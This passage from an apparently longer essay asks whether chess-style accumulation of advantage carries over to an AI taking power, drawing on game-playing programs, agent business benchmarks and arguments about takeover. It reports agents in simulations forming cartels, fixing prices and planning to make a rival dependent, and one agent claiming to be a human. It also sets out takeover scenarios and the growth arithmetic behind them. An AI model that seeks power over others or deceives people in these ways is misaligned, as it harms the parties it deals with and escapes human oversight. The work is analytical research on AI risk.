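AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had to learn a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. The first turns a board or video screen into a set of numbers. The second takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next set of numbers and any immediate reward. The third estimates which actions are promising and how much reward is still to come. MuZero can then run Monte Carlo tree search on its own predictions. The numbers need not describe a real board, because training adjusts them only to improve the predictions.

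With 800 rounds of search per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. An engine can therefore plan well without being given the rules. But MuZero first needed a huge number of practice games, each with a definite result.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, many of which award points throughout play. Here it learned to predict

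z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the next n rewards, γ is the discount rate and ν is the search's estimate of all later reward. As in the Bellman equation, a single score stands in for everything after step n.

On a scale where a human tester scores 100 percent, MuZero's median score was 2,041 percent. Search helped much less than it did in Go, and its benefit levelled off at about 100 rounds. MuZero still played well using only its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had gained the benefits of search during training, much like the searchless chess networks.

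The previous record holder, R2D2, is better evidence on play without planning because it did no search even during training. It learned directly from rewards and reached a median of 1,921 percent. But MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games and needed about half as much play to learn. In a closer comparison on Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers retrained MuZero's network with R2D2's learning method and no search. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

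A program can score very well without explicit search, at least when the game gives rewards along the way. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb, jump and dodge an enemy to reach a key before scoring anything.

### Games without instructions

MuZero could practise as much as it needed and always received a score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which an agent plays an unfamiliar game without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The prompt gives winning as the goal but doesn't define it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

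An agent earns credit for each level it completes, and more if it uses few actions:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 would score 1 percent. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the person, which rules out most blind trial and error. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes a fifteenth of the total.

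The best model on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. An agent could get the same score by completing the first level of about one game in 13 as efficiently as a person, and no other levels. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent (rounded to 30.2 in the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*), and the next best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

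Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a task. A harness controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how it organizes its planning (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

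| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like scores are 62.7 for Astra and 7.8 for Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for Sol, the company's older model, from the same two features. With them enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

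Remembering earlier work therefore mattered more to Astra's score than how much it reasoned before each action. This may also explain why Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning on the Standard harness. With hidden reasoning switched off, it may have written more of its thinking into notes it could reread later.

For the same reason, the 96.7 percent score without extra reasoning does not show that Astra succeeded without a plan. Its notes on the Standard harness included ordered lists of changes to make. In another setup, which let it write and run code, it built search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

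ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can quickly work out unfamiliar rules and goals. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But the test has little to do with gathering advantages, because the agent gets no credit for a better position until it finishes the level.

### Hidden information and rival players

StarCraft II more closely resembles accumulating resources. Two players mine minerals and gas, build bases and raise armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind describe their program AlphaStar in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the game's public server.

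During play, AlphaStar's network chose each action from current and remembered observations, without building a search tree. It had first learned to imitate human players from about 971,000 games, then played against a league of other programs, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. Some of these programs were trained to find its weaknesses. The ordinary self-play that left KataGo open to the ring attack included no such opponents.

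AlphaStar shows that a program can build an economy and win under hidden information without explicit search, but people had supplied some of its strategy. During training, it also earned rewards for following the order in which a human player had built buildings and units, and it did much worse without human data. Its memory could also have let it follow one plan for a whole game, but Vinyals and colleagues did not test whether it did.

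In a game with more than two players, gaining an advantage can turn the others against the leader. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each centre supports one army or fleet. The players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and promises aren't binding. A player who takes a fifth centre may provoke three neighbours into an alliance, a risk that a chess player doesn't face when winning a pawn.

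Meta's Cicero, which could both negotiate and play, competed anonymously against 82 people in 40 online games of Diplomacy (*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*, 2022). If nobody won outright, players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held. If the centres were split 10, 8, 8 and 8, the leader would get 100/292 of the points, or 34 percent. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent, about twice the human average of 12.4, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

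Cicero planned explicitly each turn by predicting the other players' orders from the board and their messages, then repeatedly revising these predictions and its own intended orders in light of each other. A value network scored the likely results, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the chosen orders. But Cicero made a new plan each turn and did not commit to a route to 18 centres. Its results therefore support the idea that a player can build an advantage without a fixed plan, but not that it can do so without looking ahead.

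*DipLLM* (2025) reports better results than Cicero's in the version of Diplomacy without messages, using 1.5 percent as much training data. Its developers trained a language model towards an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Much of the strategic computation therefore seems to happen in training, as with the chess networks that learned Stockfish's scores. Without messages, players also can't negotiate, which is the main way they respond to a leader.

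Ordinary language models struggled with Diplomacy until recently. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the tested models, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish a minimal single-player version. The researchers stopped the rest after 20 game years. Months later, in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues improved the text description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete full games, including negotiation, without special training. The larger models played best. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from how researchers presented the game. Finishing a game is still far short of Cicero's results against people.

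### Growing an empire without watching the rivals

In the Civilization games, players found cities, develop technology, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. They start with most of the map hidden and can win in several ways, so a larger economy helps even before a player has decided how to win. This makes the series a better test of open-ended accumulation than most games.

*CivRealm* (Qi et al., 2024) is a test built on an open-source game of this type. Its basic language agent looked at a five-by-five area around each unit and wrote out its reasoning before each command. Agents of this kind and programs trained by trial and error both struggled with the full game.

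Newer agents can play Civilization VI but often fail to follow their own plans. In *CivBench*, Andrews and Heagerty (2026) gave models from four families 76 tools for reading the game state and issuing orders. The agents regularly wrote down what they intended to do next, but they carried out only 48 to 66 percent of these commitments within ten turns, depending on the model.

An unkept commitment isn't always a mistake, since engines also change course when the position changes. The measure doesn't distinguish agents that changed their minds for a good reason from agents that forgot. The agents more clearly failed to watch their opponents. Their instructions were to check every 20 turns how close each player was to victory, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats that a check could have revealed in advance, they didn't check at all in the last 20 turns.

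An agent can keep adding cities and income while a rival is about to win in another way. KataGo made a similar mistake when it counted a doomed ring of stones as an asset, but the Civilization agents could have found the warning with one query. These results come from 23 runs, which Andrews and Heagerty consider too few to rank the models. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) mentions similar evidence from BALROG, a collection of game tests in which models also failed to act on what they knew.

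### Running a business for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) comes closer to the argument about AI because the agent accumulates money. Language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but doing them all consistently for months is hard. Backlund and Petersson note that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources could be used for harm.

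Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original test, started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run lost money. Every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude treated stock as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to refill the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a shortage of memory alone does not explain them.

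Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. An agent has one simulated year, and only its final bank balance counts. It can search for suppliers, negotiate by email, take notes and set reminders. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The best results as of 23 September 2026, averaged over five runs each, were:

| Model | Final balance |
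|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, had reached just under $5,500, according to Futurism. The newest models are much better but could still improve a lot. Epoch AI, a research organization, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure as $206 a day for 302 days rather than measuring it from a person's play.

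The bank balance is a good final score but a poor evaluation function for daily decisions. If an agent buys 200 drinks at 75 cents each and later sells them for $2 each, its balance falls by $150 before it rises by $400. An agent that always chose the action with the highest immediate balance would never buy stock, and the daily fee would use up its $500 in 250 days. To avoid this, the agent must look ahead to the sales or have learned what stock is worth. The stock's value also depends on the date, because drinks still in storage at the end of the year count for nothing.

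Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. This resembles positional play because many small improvements add up without one decisive deal. But the agents also write out their reasoning and use notes and reminders to plan ahead.

In the Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer. The model wrote that it saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It was also the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

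This is the clearest case in these trials of an agent seeking power over another party as well as money. The agent seems to have noticed the opportunity during the game, without a long-term plan to dominate the market, but it reasoned explicitly about how the dependence would help it. In this respect it is like a strong chess player who sees how a particular exchange will restrict the opponent, and unlike a system that gathers power without representing why power is useful.

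Cooperation between the agents did not always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later Arena test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A rival's response can therefore undo an agent's advantage, which does not happen in the single-player test.

*AutoVend* (2026) surveys a growing number of successors. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench has agents run up to four online stores that share a warehouse. AutoVend itself examines how agents handle several vending sites. It is hard to tell from a final total why an agent succeeded, so some of the new tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions, which could help distinguish steady improvement from one lucky deal.

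### A real shop

In Anthropic's 2025 *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. It looked for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. According to its prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

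Claudius found suppliers for unusual products but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into discounts and into selling tungsten cubes below cost. It also claimed for a time to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

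Claudius could have avoided these mistakes without long calculation. It failed to take obvious profits and did not protect the money it had. Unlike a chess engine, which an opponent can't talk into giving up a rook, Claudius had customers who could ask for discounts all day. Late in 2025, *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested a similar agent in their newsroom and got it to give products away.

The shop became profitable in a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). This phase introduced newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent acting as chief executive. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so the improvement came partly from more explicit planning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*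 reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

Andon Labs has continued such trials outside Anthropic. By August 2025, it had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents make all the business decisions but still depend on people for physical work, and can pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

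### Accumulation without explicit planning

Of these tests, only the video games clearly show accumulation without explicit planning. R2D2 collected points and AlphaStar built economies without searching through future moves. Both learned from enormous amounts of play, and nobody in these studies tested whether their networks looked ahead internally.

The business agents gather money over a much longer period, but they also write out reasoning, keep notes and set reminders, so researchers can't separate the effects of accumulation and planning in their results. Researchers could test a simpler agent that, without written reasoning or notes, estimates the year-end balance after each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Apparently nobody has published such a test. If the simpler agent did nearly as well as Astra, that would be much stronger evidence for the argument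 from positional play than any current result.

Such an agent would still have a target, which most decisions outside a simulation lack. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told exactly how they will be scored and when the year ends, so they know when to stop buying stock and turn it into cash. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal, but every level has one, and the game shows when the agent has reached it. Project Vend came closest to having no fixed end, since the shop could keep trading, but profit still measured Claudius's success, and it would fail if its balance reached zero.

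## Whether the analogy survives without fixed rules, scores and endings

Outside games and simulations, other people can change the rules partway through, no final result shows what each asset was worth, and there may never be an ending. Writers on AI disagree about how much of the lesson from chess applies under those conditions.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a weak player watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same move for either of them, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn, but can be confident that they will get there.

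The passenger needs to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, drives well and knows the city. In Kasparov's case, the rules of chess define the goal and his past games show his ability. But people trying to predict what an advanced AI will do in the world may not know its goal, and they have no record of similar contests.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. A thermostat doesn't search or represent the future, so a predictable result doesn't require a plan. But the system does have to measure what it controls. A thermostat uses a thermometer for this, and a player who accumulates advantages has to use an evaluation function.

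Another commenter points out that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A chess player who makes a sound sacrifice does accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but only because they can judge where the sacrifice leads, through calculation or a good evaluation.

In *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* (May 2023), Christopher King draws a different lesson from chess. He writes that computers used roughly the piece values people had worked out in the 18th century, found no new openings and won with ugly moves. He suggests that an AI might likewise take power through steps that anyone could take but that look pointless. In his invented example, someone gets a phone call offering free mayonnaise and a day later is in a cult that is breaking into an armoury in Mexico.

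One commenter objected that the old engines' ugly moves were a weakness. The engines won anyway because people could not calculate as well, and newer engines such as AlphaZero play elegantly. Others defended King by pointing to speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible, which often look absurd because they exploit programming errors. But players usually find such tricks by practising repeatedly on an exact copy of the game, much as the attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, and an AI has no copy of Mexico to practise on.

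A further comment suggests running a dozen stupid plans at once, since only one would need to succeed. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. But the plans would probably not be independent, because the first public failure would put people on guard against the rest.

Chess may even understate the value of intelligence. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an account of an amateur's handicap games against Stockfish, argues that engines may already be close to perfect play, which probably leads to a draw, so there is little room for a stronger player to do better. The world, by the same argument, is so far beyond anyone's ability that even a small edge might be decisive. A reply to the comment is that people act under great uncertainty and the effects of their actions add up smoothly. If so, a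 single brilliant move is less likely, but accumulating advantage gradually would suit such a world rather well.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* applies the same thinking to gaps in ability, arguing that an AI that beat people at everything except the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, would still be capable of taking over the world. Such a gap may never matter, but that depends on how hard people look for it and whether they have AI tools to help.

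### The case that chess misleads

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the world rewards long-term strategy much less than chess does. So many people interact, and small disturbances grow so quickly, that beyond some point even the cleverest forecaster's predictions become useless. Elaborate weather models, for example, beat simple ones over days or weeks, but further ahead they can do little better than the seasonal average. On this view, AI will have its greatest advantage in work that people can check soon after it is done, such as engineering, and its smallest in leading a company or a country.

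Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They reason that if the ability to process information decided success in leadership, companies would recruit their leaders from the very highest scorers. This is weak evidence, because boards choose executives for many reasons, and we can infer little from differences among people about a system that could read every contract a company had ever signed.

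The argument from chaos is stronger, but it applies to some things more than others. We cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year, but we can predict that July in Stockholm will be warmer than January. Economic growth and technical progress have also continued for long periods without returning to an average. A party that has more money or computing power than its rivals this year will probably still have more next year, even if the details are unpredictable. Chess players rely on positional judgement when they cannot calculate, so unpredictability is in one respect a reason to play positionally.

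Barak and Edelman doubt strategies that depend on a branching tree of moves and countermoves, but they allow for "greedy" ones, in which each step improves something measurable, such as market share. Their objection to an AI takeover by such steps is that an AI adviser could explain them to people. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against another run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little or no advantage.

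An AI might instead have superhuman intuition and make choices that it can't explain but that turn out well years later. Barak and Edelman raise this possibility but say that nothing in deep learning so far supports it. The searchless chess networks do make long-term sacrifices, which is some evidence for it, but there are no data on running a company comparable to the billions of scored moves they were trained on.

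Whitby (2000) raised a much older objection in *A metaphor*, part of a longer work on how to avoid a robot takeover. He rejects, as simple and wrong, the comparison of a takeover to a board game in which robots slowly build up their forces until they dominate every part of the board and people resign. The comparison requires a closed world, prescribed rules of movement and a machine with a motive to play. He thinks a takeover becomes less likely the less the world resembles a formal game.

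The first two of these conditions also protect the weaker side. A chess program can't add pieces to the board or bribe the arbiter, whereas an AI in an open world might find moves that nobody had thought to forbid. The need for a motive is a better objection. Programmers give a chess engine winning as its only goal. Outside games, the motive has to come from somewhere else, which is why much of the wider argument depends on instrumental convergence. Whitby therefore advises against giving machines any need or desire to start playing.

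The Effective Altruism Forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries and found no secret shortcut to winning. Experts can usually explain its moves, at least after playing out a few variations. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The average quality of moves in world championship games shows no sudden jump after engines became superhuman. The essay infers that an AI asked to make paperclips would probably buy good equipment and build factories near its sources of metal and energy, as a competent manager would, only more efficiently.

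This is a good argument against expecting magic, but it supports the argument from positional play, because the essay describes engines as winning by controlling the centre, gaining space and restricting the opponent's options more consistently than people do. Its estimate for a handicap match also now looks too low. Counting each pawn as 200 Elo points, it estimated that playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, far below the level that the Leela odds bots have since reached in blitz.

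Go fits the essay less well, as a commenter on it notes. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that after AlphaGo their moves became better and more often departed from earlier games. The same commenter suggests comparing noughts and crosses, then chess, then Go. A perfect player has no advantage over a competent adult at noughts and crosses, and superhuman play looks stranger as the game gets richer. If that trend continued, the world would offer more surprises than Go, though three games are not many to extrapolate from.

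### Which tasks are like chess?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. Engines beat people largely because people calculate slowly, and few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

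In his slides *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. He says people are limited by computation in chess and by knowledge in medical research, while writing has intrinsic limits. According to the blog post *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, chess is a halfway case, because its patterns suit human judgement but it is orderly enough that trillions of exact computations still help.

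*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, questions whether anyone can tell the limits of a task from the limits of the people doing it. It reports that predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent, and that lack of speed had not held people back. It also says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

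It also uses chess history against the idea that people with AI tools will keep up. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and an engine, and in 2017 he was still arguing that such teams beat the strongest engines playing alone. According to the reply, the human became useless in about 2013, so the partnership worked for about fifteen years. That doesn't tell us how long it would last in business or politics, but the arguments of Barak and Edelman and of Narayanan and Kapoor both depend on it lasting there.

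### When other players can change the rules

In the 1970s, the Texan brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt began buying silver, and by the end of 1979 they and their partners held an enormous position. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to $49.45 in January 1980. That month, the New York commodity exchange limited how much silver any one trader could hold, then allowed only trades that reduced existing positions. By 27 March the price had fallen to $10.80. A holding of 100 million ounces would have lost nearly $3.9 billion in value since the January peak.

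A chess player cannot ask the arbiter to close an open file that the opponent controls, but the exchange could do something similar, and it did so because the Hunts had accumulated so much. An advantage can therefore be lost because it is so large. People can also leave the game by refusing to trade with an AI system or by cutting off its electricity.

The best defense of the analogy is that institutions usually change slowly. Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining by the 1880s, but Congress did not pass the Sherman Antitrust Act until 1890, and the Supreme Court did not break up the company until 1911. An agent that gained advantages faster than courts and legislatures responded would face nearly fixed rules for most of its rise. Property and contract law would also protect its gains, as the rules of chess protect a knight on an outpost.

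Small steps may also fail to provoke a response. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling describes a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then starts to wade, without ever clearly disobeying. Governments face the same difficulty when a rival advances a little at a time. But an AI would have to guess which step people would refuse to accept, and the Hunts guessed wrong despite decades of experience in business.

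An agent that accumulates advantages may also gain influence over the rules. A company can lobby for a favourable law, and an AI system that many officials relied on for drafting might somewhat influence what they wrote. The value of an advantage therefore depends on who will be able to change the rules later, so the lack of fixed rules doesn't favour one side in general. Chess evaluation functions don't have to estimate who will have that power.

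### Learning what a resource is worth

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage used two proverbs to contrast ways of choosing in a world too large to survey. Following "Look before you leap" literally would mean considering everything that might happen and choosing one policy for the rest of life, while following "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means isolating the decision at hand. Savage called the simplified setting for such a decision a small world, which contains only the possibilities the person has decided to distinguish.

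Savage thought it utterly ridiculous to apply "look before you leap" to a whole life, and beyond human power to apply it even to a picnic or a game of chess. Chess players therefore don't succeed by looking at everything. Their advantage is that a full description of the position includes everything that can affect its value under the rules. A company's accounts are also a small world, in Savage's term, but a new law or an epidemic can make them irrelevant overnight.

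The psychologist Robin Hogarth's work on intuition helps to explain why games are such a good source of evaluation functions. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), he calls a learning environment kind if feedback is prompt and accurate, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a physician in early 20th-century New York who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and so gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

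Self-play is about as kind as a learning environment can be. Every game has a definite result, and practice games have the same rules as the games that count. As Barak and Edelman point out, a program can also go back to an earlier position and try another move. Nobody can rerun the last ten years with one investment changed to see what that investment contributed.

They add that learning from final results gets harder as the path gets longer. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 36 percent of attempts survive 20 steps but only 0.6 percent survive 100, which leaves a learner hardly any successes to learn from. Chess programs avoid much of this problem because they can play millions of games and learn to score positions before the game ends.

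An AI can learn from people's records instead of its own replays. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens, or pieces of words, in a year. At that rate, reading a trillion tokens of training text would take about 500,000 years (they write 5 million years, apparently a slip). Those texts describe how many businesses and wars turned out. But they record only the one course that history took, and writers pay more attention to people who succeeded than to those who made the same choices and failed.

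Prices are another kind of score. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a price summarizes information scattered among many people. If tin becomes scarce, the higher price leads its users to economize even if they don't know why it rose. An agent that knows what an asset would sell for can roughly estimate its usefulness without playing out many possible futures.

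But money is more like a count of the pieces than a positional score. It is hard to tell from market value whether a supplier will stay loyal or a regulator is about to act, just as the piece values don't account for an outpost. As the business simulations showed, even buying stock looks like a loss to an agent that watches only its bank balance. Market prices also reflect small transactions. The Hunts could not have sold all their silver at $49, because selling would have driven the price down.

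### Goodhart's law

A rough score becomes less reliable when someone pursues it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Central banks had noticed that the money supply moved with prices and spending. When they tried to manage the economy by targeting the money supply, the relationship became unreliable. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

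Part of the effect is statistical. If the true values of many options and the errors in their scores are normally distributed and vary equally, then on average half of the highest-scoring option's lead over the average is error. Pursuing a high score does further damage when it changes the situation. For example, a company that rewards staff for the number of sales may get many small sales to customers who return the goods.

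Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one network's scores in place of human judgement, trained smaller networks to imitate those scores, and then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller networks. At first, the scores from both the smaller networks and the original network rose. With more optimization, the smaller networks' scores kept rising while the original network's scores began to fall.

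Barak and Edelman acknowledge this risk in a footnote, where they say an AI engineer might design a bridge that does well on load tests but badly in use. They expect regularization, a family of techniques that discourage extreme solutions, to deal with this. That is plausible for bridges, which engineers can test before anyone crosses them, but less reassuring for an agent collecting influence, because nobody can test how well influence will hold up before rivals push against it. Even after millions of games in which to correct its scores, KataGo still counted doomed stones as an asset.

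Goodhart's law is therefore a problem both for people who want to control an AI and for an AI that tries to gain control. A system that pursued money or computing power because these usually help might alarm governments by acquiring more than it could use. This is a reason to doubt that it would end up securely in control, but it could still do great harm in a failed attempt.

### A lead that never becomes a win

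Outside games, a lead may never become final control, because no rule ends the contest before rivals or their successors can catch up. Britain was far ahead in industry for much of the 19th century, but the United States and Germany had both overtaken it in steel production before 1900. In chess, a player who reaches a winning position and makes no mistakes will win, and the game will end before the opponent can recover.

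On the other hand, an actor that builds up an advantage may not need to turn it into a final win. The chess networks that shuffled their pieces in won positions sometimes drew because the rules penalize repetition and delay, but a firm or a state can stay dominant for decades without such a penalty. Some outcomes during that time are also final for the people who suffer them. Britain's steel industry later fell behind, but that did not undo the harm to the peoples Britain had conquered.

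Whether a lead lasts depends a great deal on whether it feeds its own growth. Suppose an AI-run enterprise starts with 1 percent as many resources as everyone else combined. The time it needs to draw level is

years = ln(100) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

where g is its yearly growth rate and h is everyone else's. If g is 20 percent and h is 3 percent, the answer is about 30 years. If g is only 5 percent, it is about 240. The formula contains no checkmate, and the enterprise needs no particular plan for reaching parity. But it assumes that growth does not slow as the enterprise gets larger, and that for decades everyone else neither copies its methods nor tries to stop it.

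Without a defined ending, an agent would also find it hard to judge when it had enough advantage to act. A chess player stops improving the position when an attack will win. An agent with no such test might keep accumulating advantage for too long, or act too early and lose what it had. Its opponents would also find it hard to judge when their position was lost, because they would have no score to check.

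### More than two players

Chess and Go have two players, and one can gain only what the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that finite games of this kind have a definite value, which each player can secure whatever the other does, so a single number can describe a chess position. When there are three or more players, or when players can share gains, a position may have no single value, because the outcome depends on who cooperates with whom.

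Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote. Ann and Bob agree to take $50 each. Carl, who would get nothing, offers Bob $60 and keeps $40. Ann can then offer Carl $50, and so on. For every possible division, some majority would prefer a different one. Ann's $50 was not secure in the way an outpost is, because she kept it only until Bob got a better offer.

Outside two-player games, other players can combine against a leader, as they often do in Diplomacy, but they may also help one. Trade leaves both sides better off, so customers and governments might give a useful AI system more money and access, whereas chess players don't help their opponents. An AI that gained resources this way would meet less resistance than a chess engine does. It would also depend on partners who could change their minds, and several AI systems with different goals might compete for the same partners.

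### People who worked without a complete plan

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended step-by-step decisions in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom wrote that officials in practice compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose among them and expect to return to the problem. In theory, an official who must control inflation should rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and work out which serves those values best. Officials can even agree on a step while disagreeing about its purpose. Liberals might extend old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, and conservatives to reduce union demands for private pensions.

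This is close to acting without a plan, in that it commits to no particular route. Lindblom added in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a quick succession of small changes can transform a society faster than an occasional large one. But his officials look ahead a little at every step. Their method also relies on many groups watching and correcting one another, so it is better evidence that small steps can govern a country than that one party can use them to take it over.

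Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of solving them stay much the same. When conditions change quickly, a slight improvement on last year's policy may be useless. Positional play has a similar requirement, since an outpost is valuable only because the way knights move doesn't change.

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined strategy as a pattern in a series of decisions or actions, whether or not anyone had intended it. In *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), he and James Waters call the pattern emergent when no one intended it. A common example is Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market in 1959. Richard Pascale interviewed the executives involved and reported in 1984 that they had meant to sell larger motorcycles, but these broke down on long American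 roads. The small Super Cubs they rode on errands in Los Angeles attracted attention, so they began selling those.

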